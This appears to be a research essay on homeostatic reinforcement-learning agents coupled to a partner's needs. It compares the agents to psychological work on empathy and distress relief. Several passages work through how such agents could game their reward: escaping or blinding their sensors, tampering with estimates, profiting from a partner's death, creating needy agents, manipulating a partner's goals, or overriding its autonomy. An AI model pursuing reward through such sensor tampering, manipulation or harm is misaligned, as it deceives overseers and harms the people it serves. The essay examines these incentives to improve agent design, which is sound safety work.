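The distress also continues after the need is met. If B then eats until it is full, A's total is still 2.67 on that step, followed by 0.67, 0.67 and 0.17. Own-drive coupling without a delay would have given A its whole reward at once. Here the reward is spread over several steps, and A has to work out which action earned it. A's total also depends on past distress, so it can't be predicted from both agents' present energy alone. Yoshida and Man's networks include a form of memory, which might help, but the networks weren't tested on this problem.

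When both agents are equally distressed, the echo is multiplied by w at each step. It halves in one step at w = 0.5, in about seven at 0.9 and in about 69 at 0.99. At w = 1 it never fades, and at 1.1 it doubles about every seven steps. For N identical agents the factor is w(N − 1), so at w = 0.4 the echo fades more slowly among three agents than between two. Heifetz and colleagues discuss the same threshold of 1 for people who slightly misjudge one another's utility. Below it, repeated reassessment corrects a small mistake, and above it the mistake grows.

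A designer who looked only at the discounted total could miss this growth. With a one-step delay, the best policy weights the partner's need by γw instead of w, and the discounted total is finite as long as γw is below 1. At γ = 0.99 and w = 1.005, the total is finite, but an initial disturbance still grows about 147-fold in 1,000 steps.

### Learning at the same time

When two agents learn together, each agent's reward also changes as its partner improves or makes mistakes. The rescues in Yoshida and Man's field task are the best evidence that two-way coupling can work, but they come only from two agents that share one network and use own-drive coupling with w = 0.5. Separate learners with different weights might settle into less equal arrangements, such as one agent doing all the fetching.

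Replacing own drive with total drive in that task should make little difference. It would multiply the drive by 1.33, but the learning algorithm rescales its estimates of how good each action was, which removes most of the effect of a constant multiplier on the choice of actions. In larger groups, total-drive coupling should make learning noisier because more of each agent's reward depends on what the others do. With five agents at w = 0.2, the needs of the other four together count 0.8 times as much as the agent's own need under own-drive coupling and 2 times as much under total-drive coupling.

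Own-drive coupling can also create a feedback loop if distress harms the body. Yoshida and Man want their agents to be "vulnerable", meaning that a body in poor condition is harder to look after, and in the field task a very hungry agent can't move. Suppose distress also burns energy, so each unit of an agent's coupled drive adds k units to its own drive. An uncoupled agent is stable if k is below 1. For two coupled agents, the condition is k(1 + w) < 1, so at w = 0.5 the limit on k falls to about 0.67. At k = 0.8, either agent would be stable alone, but together they would keep raising each other's drives.

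## Empathy or relief of one's own distress

When a coupled agent feeds its partner, its own drive falls. Yoshida and Man introduce their model with the human equivalent, in which seeing someone suffer causes "personal distress" and an urge to help. Many psychologists regard such helping as self-interested, because the helper is trying to feel better. If they are right, coupling can make an agent helpful without making it altruistic, and the agent may stop helping once it finds an easier way to lower its drive.

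### The argument that the agent is selfish

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent acts to lower its own drive.
2. Its partner's need matters to it only through that drive.
3. Something that matters only because it leads to something else is a means to that other thing.

It follows that helping is a means to the agent's own relief.

This conclusion rules out altruism as philosophers usually define it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, altruists sometimes act on an *ultimate* desire for another person's well-being, while egoism holds that all ultimate desires are self-interested. A desire is ultimate if the person does not hold it for the sake of something else. Wanting to go to Main Street because the espresso bar is there is only an instrumental desire.

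The third premise is almost a definition. Whether the first is true depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Sanyal's planning agent predicts its own internal state under each plan and picks the plan with the best score, so it does act to improve its own state. Yoshida and Man's trained Possessor doesn't calculate its drive, which only affected its rewards during training. The fall in drive explains how the Possessor learned to pass food, but that doesn't mean it passes food in order to lower its drive. Similarly, evolution may have favoured parents who care for their young because this spreads the parents' genes, but a parent can still want the young to thrive for their own sake.

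Philosophers disagree about what to call motives that come from reward. The encyclopedia describes a 2019 proposal by Piccinini and Schulz, who count a reward-learned desire for another's well-being as "non-classical" altruism because its content is altruistic but its origin is selfish. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that some helping is just habit, which people repeat because it was rewarded in the past, with no ultimate desire behind it. Such helping is neither egoistic nor altruistic. Habit may be the best description of the trained Possessor's behavior, since nothing in its design clearly corresponds to a desire.

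The second premise is true by construction but ambiguous, because "drive" can mean either an internal state that the partner's need causes, such as discomfort, or the formula that ranks outcomes. Under additive coupling, the formula includes the partner's hunger as one of its terms, so the drop in drive when the partner eats is just the drop in that term, not a further benefit that feeding the partner causes.

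If reducing its own drive were enough to make an agent selfish, every agent that maximises a reward would be selfish. An agent whose own needs were removed from the formula, leaving only D = D_partner, would starve itself to feed its partner, yet by this argument it would still be seeking its own relief. An agent with a negative coupling weight would gain from its partner's hunger. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, pointed out that a vengeful person's wish to see someone harmed is neither self-interested nor a wish for that person's good. The argument puts the self-sacrificing agent, the vengeful agent and an agent that only feeds itself in the same category, so a designer can't use it to predict how any of them will behave.

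This reply shows that the argument doesn't prove selfishness, but it doesn't prove altruism either, because a term in a formula isn't a desire. The reply is also weaker for state coupling, because anything that lowers the felt deficit brings relief, including the overeating described earlier.

A more practical approach is to test whether the agent still helps when it can get relief without helping. If it helps only to get relief, it should switch to an easier way when one is available. Psychologists have used this test on people since the early 1980s.

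### Three explanations of why people help

*Why help others?* traces the relief explanation back to Charles Darwin, who wrote that people relieve another's suffering to relieve their own painful feelings. The psychologist Jane Piliavin and her colleagues developed a modern version called *aversive-arousal reduction*. In this account, seeing someone in need is unpleasantly arousing, and people choose the least burdensome way to end the feeling, which may be helping or walking away.

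Robert Cialdini's *negative-state relief* model holds that people help when another person's trouble makes them sad, because they have learned that helping improves their mood. Any other way of cheering up should work as well. A state-coupled agent behaves like this if it eats a spare unit of food itself to offset its partner's hunger. Cialdini's and Batson's groups tested the model in the late 1980s and got conflicting results on whether empathic people help less when they expect something else to improve their mood.

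Daniel Batson distinguishes two reactions to someone in need. *Personal distress* includes feeling alarmed, anxious and upset, and it makes people want relief for themselves. *Empathic concern* includes feeling sympathy, compassion and tenderness. Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathic concern makes people want to help the other person as an end in itself. Batson and Shaw (1991) point out in *Evidence for Altruism* that this hypothesis challenged psychologists' long-standing assumption that people help others only because it ultimately benefits themselves.

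### Batson's escape experiments

Batson and his colleagues published the best-known test in 1981. Each participant, a female student, watched a recording of an actor who appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals. The participant believed she was watching another student, Elaine, live. After two trials, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked whether the participant would take her place.

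The researchers varied how easily a participant could escape and how much empathy she felt for Elaine. A participant who refused to take the shocks could leave at once in the easy-escape condition, but had to watch eight more trials in the difficult-escape condition. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each participant a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very similar to the participant's own or very different. The table shows the percentage who agreed to take the shocks.

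| | Elaine dissimilar (low empathy) | Elaine similar (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

Among participants who had little in common with Elaine, 64% helped when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% helped when they could leave, as aversive-arousal reduction predicts. Participants who resembled Elaine helped whether or not they could leave, which suggests that ending their own discomfort was not their main aim. However, each group had only 11 people, so the drop from 64% to 18% is a difference of five people.

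In-Mind's *Altruism*, a magazine article, reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used this logic, with consistent results. In one exception from the Batson group's own series, the researchers told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who reported a lot of empathy helped less if they could easily leave. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a stronger wish to avoid pain can override an altruistic desire. It does mean that the usual pattern holds only when helping demands fairly little of the helper.

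### Objections and replications

The most serious objection is that leaving the room may not end the distress. Someone who feels little for Elaine can forget her, but someone who feels a lot may expect to go on thinking about her. That person would have a selfish reason to help even when free to leave, and the experimenters would mistake it for altruism.

To test whether people help out of empathy or to relieve their own distress, Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, varied how easily participants expected to forget the person in need. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected to forget easily. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a book chapter on this research, reports that both of their experiments supported the empathy-altruism hypothesis.

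Another objection is that similarity blurs the line between self and other. In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues reported three studies in which a feeling of "oneness" predicted helping and empathy had no causal role. They measured oneness by asking participants to choose between pairs of overlapping circles and to rate how well the word "we" described the relationship. Batson's group criticised the methods and found a clear effect of empathy in two new experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that choosing overlapping circles doesn't show that people believe they *are* the other person. A woman of 30 who saves money for herself at 70 acts in her own interest because she will be the same person, whereas the person being helped is someone else, however similar they seem.

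This objection applies more directly to machines. Batson held that the contrast between egoism and altruism is meaningful only if the helper perceives self and other as distinct individuals. A state-coupled agent that senses only its combined deficit doesn't meet that condition.

If relief is ruled out, participants may still have had motives other than altruism. They may have followed a social norm or believed that God would punish them for refusing, and even complete secrecy in a laboratory cannot rule out the second motive.

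Later studies support a link between empathy and helping more clearly than they support an altruistic motive. The encyclopedia describes a preregistered 2018 online study of 680 people that found the link. *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024) reports a replication, with 280 students, of another experiment from Batson's programme. In the original, published in 1986, participants read notes from a lonely student and could offer to spend time with her. Those who had imagined her feelings offered more time, even when nobody would know if they refused. In the replication, neither imagining her feelings nor secrecy significantly changed how much people helped, although people who reported more empathy did help more. That correlation is weaker evidence, since people who are generous for other reasons may also report more empathy.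 Neither study repeated the escape design.

In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, participants could give up some of £20 to reduce the electric shocks another person received. They kept £12.71 on average, although they watched the results of their decisions and found them distressing. People who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of empathic concern gave up more, while scores for personal distress did not predict giving. This fits Batson's distinction, but the study compared people's personalities, so it doesn't show what caused any one decision.

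### Rats and trapped cagemates

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason introduced a test of helping in rats. They put one rat in a clear plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam free. Only the free rat could open the tube's door. Over several daily sessions, free rats learned to open it without training or food reward, but they did not open tubes that were empty or held an object.

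The free rat might have opened the door because it caught its cagemate's distress, but it might also have wanted to play or to stop an unpleasant alarm call or smell. In their 2016 study, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested whether distress mattered by giving free rats the anti-anxiety drug midazolam. There were 16 rats in each group with a trapped cagemate and 8 in each group with chocolate in the tube instead. The table shows the average number of times a rat opened the door in 12 sessions.

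| Treatment of the free rat | Trapped cagemate | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 5.7 | not tested |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose of midazolam rarely freed their cagemates but often opened the door for chocolate, so the drug had not made them too sleepy or confused to open it. Nadolol, which blocks some of the body's stress responses without entering the brain, did not reduce how often rats freed their cagemates (4.3 openings), which suggests that midazolam worked by acting on the brain.

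The chocolate comparison is less convincing than it looks, because drugs of this type can make food taste better, which might have offset a general loss of motivation. Rats on the low dose also made almost the same number of rescues as rats given salt water, although they did not get significantly faster over the 12 days.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that the free rat has to share its cagemate's distress before it will help, and that it isn't just avoiding an unpleasant cue. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the relief explanation also predicts that midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, will reduce helping. The drug could make an alarm call less unpleasant, and a calm rat has no distress to relieve.

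In a further experiment, the researchers taped the door shut for 40 minutes and measured how much the stress hormone corticosterone rose in 20 free rats. They then ran the usual test for 12 days. The rats with the largest rises took the longest to open the door, and the size of the rise accounted for about half of the variation in opening times. Additive coupling predicts the opposite, because an agent that responds more strongly to its partner's need gets more reward for relieving it.

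Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues suggest that moderate stress promotes helping, while too little or too much prevents it. Very distressed rats may also have kept away from the tube, which would be a form of escape. But the hormone corticosterone also rises with pleasant excitement, so it is an imperfect measure of distress.

Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that free rats open the door because they want company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reply that rats on midazolam should then have opened it for a cagemate as readily as for chocolate. This reply depends on the drug not reducing the wish for company, but they note that drugs of this type can reduce the release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour. A 2015 experiment by Nobuya Sato and colleagues is better evidence for their view. Rats opened a door to let a soaked companion out of a pool of water, but didn't open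 it when the pool was dry, even though opening it would have given them company either way.

Relief could still explain the helping. In the standard test, the free rat has to stay in an arena 50 centimetres square for an hour, much like a participant who must keep watching Elaine. In 2019, Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues added a dark compartment where the free rat could retreat. Nearly all of the rats still freed their cagemates, but they took longer than rats that could not retreat. Relief may therefore be part of the motive, though a preference for dark places would also delay helping.

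### When escape lowers the drive

Whether a coupled agent gains by escaping depends on whether its drive includes the partner's true condition (*actual-state coupling*) or only what the agent perceives of it (*perceived coupling*). Yoshida and Man's 2024 simulations use actual-state coupling, so a Possessor that walks to the far end of the corridor still has the Partner's hunger in its drive. Perceived coupling is more realistic for a robot, which has to rely on sensors.

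Suppose an agent is at its set point next to a partner with a deficit of 2. As in the earlier examples, an agent's own drive is the square of its deficit and w = 0.5, so the agent's total drive is 0 + 0.5 × 2² = 2. Helping uses one unit of the agent's energy and brings the partner to its set point. Walking away uses half a unit. The agent can also look away or turn its sensor down by half without using any energy. Under perceived coupling, a need that the agent can't perceive counts as zero.

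| Action | Reward, perceived coupling | Reward, actual-state coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and watch | 0 | 0 |
| Help | 1 | 1 |
| Walk away | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Look away | 2 | 0 |
| Turn the sensor down by half | 1 | 0 |

An agent with perceived coupling and an agent with actual-state coupling get the same reward for helping, so a test with no way to escape doesn't distinguish them. If the agents can leave, the one with perceived coupling does, and its partner stays hungry. The one with actual-state coupling helps, because leaving would only use up energy.

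Turning the sensor down also removes the agent's reason to help later. With the sensor at half strength, the agent's total drive is 1. Helping would still use a unit of energy and leave the total drive at 1, so it would bring no reward.

Under perceived coupling, the agent's drive includes the partner's need only as the agent perceives it. The proof that reward-seeking minimises discounted drive therefore does not guarantee that the agent will reduce the partner's actual need.

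Escape is worth less if the agent has to come back. Suppose the agent returns after ten steps, finds its partner with a deficit of 3, and only watches. With γ = 0.9, the return subtracts 4.5 × 0.35 ≈ 1.57 from the total for leaving. That total falls to 0.18, even without counting the energy for the walk back. Helping at the start would have been worth 1.

### A selfish agent that passes Batson's test

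Memory also makes escape less effective. If the agent still registers a fraction ρ of its partner's need after leaving, its total drive is 0.25 + 4wρ, compared with 1 if it helps. With w = 0.5, it leaves only if ρ is below 0.375. An agent with a better memory helps even though it could leave, as critics of the Elaine experiment said a selfish person might.

Stronger coupling has the same effect as better memory. For example, two agents might both retain 20% of the perceived need after leaving, one with w = 0.5 and the other with w = 1.

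| Agent | Drive if it stays and watches | Drive if it helps | Drive if it leaves | Choice if it can't leave | Choice if it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.65 | Help | Leave |
| w = 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.05 | Help | Help |

This matches the pattern in Batson's results, where the weakly coupled agent corresponds to the participants who had little in common with Elaine. Yet both agents act only to lower the drive they perceive, and they forget at the same rate. The strongly coupled agent helps because leaving would take energy (0.25) and still leave it with a fifth of its distress (0.8), which together are slightly worse for it than helping. The easy-escape condition therefore can't distinguish altruism from strong distress unless leaving removes nearly all of the distress.

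That makes the experiments by Stocks and colleagues more important than the original ones. If ρ falls to 0.05, an agent that seeks only relief will help only if its weight is above 3.75, and at ρ = 0 it won't help at any weight. People who help even when they expect to forget completely are not behaving like this agent. The more strongly participants believed they would forget, the more strongly the results count against relief.

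A designer can run a stricter version on a machine, where the test does not depend on what a participant believes. The designer adds an action that lets the agent completely and permanently block its perception of its partner without penalty, then checks whether the agent uses it. An agent with actual-state coupling would have no reason to block its perception while it could still help its partner.

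### Choosing not to find out

Agents with perceived coupling can also gain by not looking at their partner. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be at its set point or to have a deficit of 2, and the agent can look for free. If it looks and finds a need, it helps and ends with a drive of 1, so looking leads to an average drive of 0.5. If it doesn't look, its drive stays at zero, so information about the partner has negative value for this agent. Under actual-state coupling, not looking leaves an average drive of 1, so the agent should look.

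Ferguson and Inzlicht (2022) note in *Reliability of the empathy selection task* that people tend to avoid empathising when they can choose another activity. This may be partly because empathising takes mental effort, so avoidance doesn't necessarily mean that they are escaping distress.

A designer can remove much of this incentive by treating an unseen need as unknown instead of zero. In the example, the agent would then use the expected value of its partner's drive, 0.5 × 4 = 2, which adds 1 to its own drive until it looks. Looking, and helping if necessary, lowers the average to 0.5. This works only if the agent averages the partner's possible drives. If it averages the deficits first, the expected deficit is 1 and adds only 0.5 to the agent's drive, so the agent gains nothing by looking. Yoshida and Man's decoder produces a single estimate of the Partner's energy, and the drive is quadratic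 in that estimate, so the decoder would have this fault if it gave average values under uncertainty.

The agent's estimate of its partner's need also has to keep changing after the agent leaves. A partner that was hungry an hour ago and has had no food since is probably hungrier now, so the agent's drive should rise too. Walking away then brings no relief, because the estimated need grows whether or not the agent is present.

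These corrections assume that the agent can't tamper with its own estimate. If it can turn down a sensor without the estimate accounting for the change, it can still get relief without helping. Calculating the reward from a separate monitor on the partner's body would prevent this as long as the agent couldn't reach the monitor. But the reward would still depend on a measurement, so a partner that faked hunger could collect food it didn't need.

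## The partner's set points, the scale and who is counted

An agent can tell whether its partner needs anything only by comparing the partner's energy with a set point, which the designer has to specify. The designer also has to choose a scale for comparing the two agents' drives and decide what happens to the partner's term when the partner dies or leaves. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use additive coupling with w = 0.5, and each drive is the square of a deviation.

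### A partner that fasts by choice

Suppose a partner is fasting for religious reasons and has an energy deficit of 3. Its drive is 9, so the agent gets a reward of 4.5 for feeding it until it is full, the same as for feeding a partner that couldn't find food. If the partner refuses a meal, the agent gets nothing for offering it. If the agent secretly mixes sugar into the partner's water, it still gets 4.5, because the formula depends only on how much energy the partner ends up with.

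The designer could instead infer the set point from the partner's choices. If the partner turned down food at a deficit of 3, its set point would be placed at that level, and the agent would leave it alone. But the formula penalises surpluses as well as deficits. If the partner changes its mind and eats one unit, its drive rises from 0 to 1 and the agent loses 0.5, which gives the agent a reason to hide the food to stop the partner from eating.

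Counting only shortfalls, as Sanyal does, removes the reason to enforce the fast, but the agent would then ignore harmful surpluses such as a high fever. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes test environments for AI safety that use a range instead of a set point. An agent is penalized only when its food or water level leaves the range. A wide range would leave a partner free to fast briefly or eat a large dinner, but the designer still has to choose its limits.

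Another option is to treat keeping the fast as one of the partner's own goals. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) suggest that people have set points for things like moral worth as well as for hunger, and note that a hamburger may be worth less to a committed vegetarian. Suppose breaking the fast adds 16 to the partner's drive. At an energy deficit of 3, a full meal removes only 9, so the agent doesn't interfere. Once the deficit passes 4, the meal removes more than 16, and the agent feeds the partner against its will.

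Any finite value for the fast eventually leads to this result. Some people would want the agent to step in for a patient with anorexia but not for a hunger striker, even though the two could have the same energy deficit. A designer who wants the agent never to feed a partner that refuses has to add a separate rule.

### A partner with a different body

The simplest way to get a partner's set point is to copy the agent's own. Sanyal's equations use one set point for both agents, as do Yoshida and Man's energy tasks. This is reasonable for two identical simulated bodies. But suppose an agent with a temperature set point of 37°C looks after a hen, which is healthy at about 41°C. The agent calculates the hen's drive as 16 and gets a reward of 8 for cooling it to 37°C. The cooling has actually raised the hen's drive from 0 to 16, measured from its own set point.

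Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tested a similar kind of copying without homeostatic rewards. Their agent imagines trading places with another agent and uses its own experience to estimate how good the other's situation is. In one experiment, a simulated robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random, and a collision could harm either one. The robot received one point for every step it kept operating. Robots that gave more weight to the estimate of the cat's situation harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive.

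Copying worked there because collisions were bad for both. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. They compare their method to the golden rule, and for cases like the socket they suggest the "platinum rule", treating others as *they* want to be treated. The agent would then have to learn the other's preferences, perhaps using a signal from the other agent when it gets them wrong.

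Yoshida and Man say that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because an agent's survival depends on them. Survival narrows the choice of set point but doesn't determine it. In the five-position task, an agent can live at any energy level between −1 and 1. The set point is 0, the middle of that range, so a partner that preferred 0.5 would count as overfed.

### Comparing two agents' drives

A coupling weight is meaningful only once the designer has fixed the units in which deficits are measured. Suppose the weight w is 0.5 and the agent and its partner both have a deficit of 3. Each then has a drive of 9, and the partner's need adds 4.5 to the agent's drive. If the partner's sensor instead reports energy in units a tenth the size, the partner's deficit becomes 30, its drive becomes 900 and its need adds 450, although its body has not changed. The designer would have to reduce w to 0.005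 to restore the original balance.

Defining drive as surprise avoids this, because changing the units doesn't change how probable one state is relative to another. But the designer still has to choose the probabilities. In the food-sharing task, the gap in drive between Low and High energy was 2.94. It would have been 4.60 with desired probabilities of 0.99 for High and 0.01 for Low, and 0.41 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

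Different needs within one body also have different units, but an animal's choices between food and water show how much it values each. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) reports broad evidence that people compare goods as different as food, money and safety on a single scale of value. But two agents don't share a brain that could compare their needs this way.

Philosophers and economists have long argued about this problem. Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) opens with a remark by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, that adding different people's happiness is like adding "20 apples to 20 pears". Levy and Peart's *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016) quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but that nobody could ever discover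 the difference if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion.

Homeostatic agents illustrate Jevons's point, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a constant doesn't change its best policy. Yoshida and Man multiplied the rewards by 100 in the five-position task, but nobody could work out that number by watching an uncoupled agent that had learned the best policy.

In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that economists have no scientific basis for comparing different people's satisfaction. He still thought governments should treat people as equals. Mises Wire quotes him as calling political calculations that fail to do so "morally revolting" in most cases. If Robbins was right, choosing the scale is a moral decision that better sensors won't settle.

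The economist John Harsanyi thought that people can compare their welfare with someone else's by imagining themselves in that person's position, with that person's tastes, and that human minds are similar enough for this to work. Yoshida and Man's decoder relies on a similar assumption that bodies are alike, which is much less plausible for a robot looking after a person.

Harsanyi also proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This gives some support to additive coupling over joint-distance coupling, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

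A designer could instead give every agent a drive of 0 at its set point and 1 at death. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, which summarises an argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, explains that if we know only how each person ranks the possible outcomes, we can compare only the top and bottom of the rankings between people. The designer therefore has to choose how drive rises between the set point and death. Setting death at 1 for everyone also makes a robot's flat battery as bad as a person's death, although someone can recharge the robot.

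Sometimes a rough scale is enough to decide whether the agent should help. Suppose the agent can lower its partner's drive by 9 by raising its own by 0.5. Helping is worthwhile at any w above 0.056, so a designer who knows only that w should be between 0.1 and 10 knows that the agent should help. The economist Amartya Sen proposed this kind of partial comparison in the 1970s.

Set points also limit the damage from a badly chosen scale. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Pihlakas suggests that homeostatic goals prevent this, because too much of a good thing becomes harmful. A partner whose drive is 100 times too large still stops benefiting from food once it is full. But when food is scarce, the partner still gets almost all of it. If the two agents are 3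 units short in total, the coupled agent minimises its drive by taking a deficit of 2.94 and leaving its partner with a deficit of 0.06.

### When a partner dies or leaves

If the designer drops a dead partner's term from the formula, the agent can be rewarded for the death. When a partner with a drive of 9 dies, the agent's drive falls by 4.5, as much as if the agent had fed the partner until it was full. The death may be worth more in the long run, because a living partner gets hungry again. If the partner's drive alternates between 0 and 1 after it is fed, and γ = 0.9, feeding it yields a total discounted reward of 4.26, while its death yields 4.5.

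The designer could instead freeze the term at its last value or set it to the highest drive the partner can reach. The table gives the agent's reward at the moment of the partner's death. It assumes that a partner dies of hunger at a deficit of 4, so the partner's highest drive is 16.

| Rule for the dead partner's term | Partner's drive was 9 | Partner was at its set point |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 4.5 | 0 |
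| Freeze it | 0 | 0 |
| Set it to the maximum | −3.5 | −8 |

Freezing a dead partner's drive removes the immediate gain from killing a hungry partner, but it creates an incentive to kill a full one, because a partner that dies at its set point counts as satisfied forever. If its drive would otherwise have been 1 on every other step, starting with the next one, the agent loses 0.26 by keeping it alive. Yoshida and Man's runs stop when either agent dies, which is equivalent to freezing both drives.

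If a dead partner is assigned the maximum drive, the agent never gains from a death. Sanyal's equations work this way, because a partner at zero energy keeps the largest possible shortfall and the agent's episode continues. This rule is too strict when a partner has an incurable condition that will hold its drive at 15 for the rest of its life. The agent will keep that partner alive, though a vet might put down an animal in a similar state. A designer who wants to allow euthanasia has to rank death above some living states, and the agent then gains by killing any partner in one of them.

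A dead partner's term can also affect how the agent looks after itself. Under additive coupling the term is a constant, so it doesn't change the reward for anything the agent does later. Under joint-distance coupling the term stays under the root with the agent's own deficits and shrinks the reward for reducing them. The reward for eating at a deficit of 1 falls from 1 to 0.04, so the agent would mostly ignore mild hunger after its partner's death.

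The rule for a partner who leaves should differ from the rule for one who dies. If the designer sets the term to its maximum when a contented partner moves away, the agent loses 8 and so has a reason to stop the partner from leaving. The agent should instead keep estimating the partner's need, whichever of them leaves.

New partners cause similar problems. If a hungry stranger's drive of 9 counts from the moment they meet, the agent loses 4.5 in reward. Feeding the stranger one step later recovers only 4.05 after discounting, so the agent does better by avoiding strangers in need. If the designer leaves the initial jump out of the reward, the agent gains 4.05 for each stranger it feeds. An agent that could start new programs with needs of their own would then gain by creating hungry ones and feeding them.

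Bussmann and colleagues handled only one other agent at a time and suggested extending their method by averaging over all the others. Under homeostatic rewards, an agent could exploit this average by bringing in contented partners. If one partner has a drive of 9 and the agent brings in two with a drive of 0, the average falls to 3 and the agent gets a reward of 3, even though the first partner is still hungry.

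### Nothing is better than zero drive

In Bussmann and colleagues' experiment, the robot received a point for every step of operation, so by its standards the cat's survival had positive value. Under a homeostatic reward, by contrast, a living partner can at best add nothing to the agent's drive. Once the partner has reached all its set points, the agent gets no reward for teaching it to play the piano or introducing it to a friend.

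This resembles negative utilitarianism, the view that the only moral aim is to minimise suffering. Smart (1958) made a well-known objection to it in *Negative Utilitarianism*. Suppose a ruler has a weapon that can kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart adds that, by the same reasoning, painlessly killing one person would benefit the victim by sparing them future toothache and illness.

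The same objection applies to a coupled agent if the designer drops dead partners' terms from the sum. Once all the partners are dead, their drives total zero forever, and no living population can do better. Setting a dead partner's term to the maximum avoids this conclusion, but a dead body no longer regulates anything, so the designer has added a separate judgement that death is bad.

Knutsson (2017) replies that Smart's objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering. That theory also implies that killing everyone would be right if happier beings replaced them. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, which people already defend in cases such as putting down an injured animal. The point is fair, but if both theories imply that killing everyone is right in some circumstances, a designer has reason not to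 give a powerful agent either one without further limits.

Knutsson also argues that positive well-being doesn't exist, and that when people say something was good for someone, they should mean only that the person would otherwise have been worse off. If so, a formula that stops at zero leaves nothing out. Many people would disagree, because friendship and music seem good in themselves and not just as relief from loneliness or boredom.

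The parallel with negative utilitarianism is also incomplete, because drive measures deviation from set points rather than suffering. A grieving person whose temperature, energy and water are all normal has a drive of zero if those are the only variables.

A designer could try to make the agent value a partner's flourishing by raising the partner's set point. Suppose a partner's condition is −3 when it is starving, 0 when it is comfortable and 3 when it is thriving. With a set point of 0, bringing the partner from −3 to 0 reduces its drive by 9, and going from 0 to 3 increases it by 9. With a set point of 10, the first change reduces the drive by 69 and the second by 51. The agent now values flourishing, but it values saving a partner from starvation only 1.35 times as much as making a comfortable partner thrive.

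Pihlakas separates the two kinds of good. In one of the test environments, food and water have upper and lower limits, while gold coins are always worth collecting, though with returns that can diminish. Pihlakas also describes a proposal by Vamplew and colleagues in which an agent satisfies its safety goals up to a threshold before it pursues anything else. A designer could treat a partner's flourishing like the gold coins and put the partner's basic needs first. The reward would then include more than the fall in drive, so the proof that maximising reward minimises deviation would no longer apply.

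### Money, autonomy and curiosity

Juechems and Summerfield also propose set points for professional status and for money, although they acknowledge that a set point for wealth seems odd. They support this with a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. The economist Henry Farber later analysed much larger sets of taxi records and found that drivers mostly worked longer when they could earn more.

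They also describe their own experiment, in which participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Payment depended on whichever animal the zoo had fewer of, and participants tended to choose the animal they were short of. This shows that people balance two goods when they need both, but it doesn't show that either good has a set point, because participants always earned more by having more of both animals.

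Juechems and Summerfield admit they don't know how people come to have their goals, but they mention the influence of friends and advertising. A coupled agent could also influence its partner's goals. If the partner has 7 units of money and wants 10, the agent gets a reward of 4.5 for helping the partner earn the other 3. It gets the same reward for persuading the partner to be content with 7, unless the designer excludes from the reward any change in drive that comes from a change in the set point.

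Autonomy fits the formula badly because it depends on who chose how decisions are divided between partner and agent, and a count of decisions leaves that out. Suppose the designer measures autonomy by how many of ten everyday decisions the partner makes for itself, with a set point of 7. A partner that makes 9 has a surplus of 2, and the agent gets a reward of 1.5 for taking one decision away. Raising the set point to 10 removes the surplus, but the agent then gets a reward for handing back decisions that the partner wanted to delegate, such as how to file its taxes.

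Curiosity fits somewhat better, because people can have too little novelty or too much, and Metoyer's grid-world agent already had a need for new views. But a set point for novelty doesn't distinguish things worth knowing from things that are merely new. An agent coupled to a bored partner could satisfy the partner's need by continually showing it random images.

Supporters of the homeostatic approach generally don't give curiosity a set point. Juechems and Summerfield describe curiosity and the wish for control as extra terms that AI researchers add to an agent's reward. Yoshida and colleagues likewise treat rewards for exploring as a complement to homeostatic rewards that helps an agent find what its body needs. On that view, a partner's curiosity would matter to a coupled agent only when it led to something like food.

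## The agent's own needs and self-preservation

A designer who couples an agent to a partner has to specify the partner's needs, but may be able to leave out the agent's own. With additive coupling, the agent's own drive can have a weight too, written here as s:

D = s × D_own + w × D_partner

Yoshida and Man use s = 1. The proof also holds for s = 0, in which case the best policy minimises only the partner's discounted drive.

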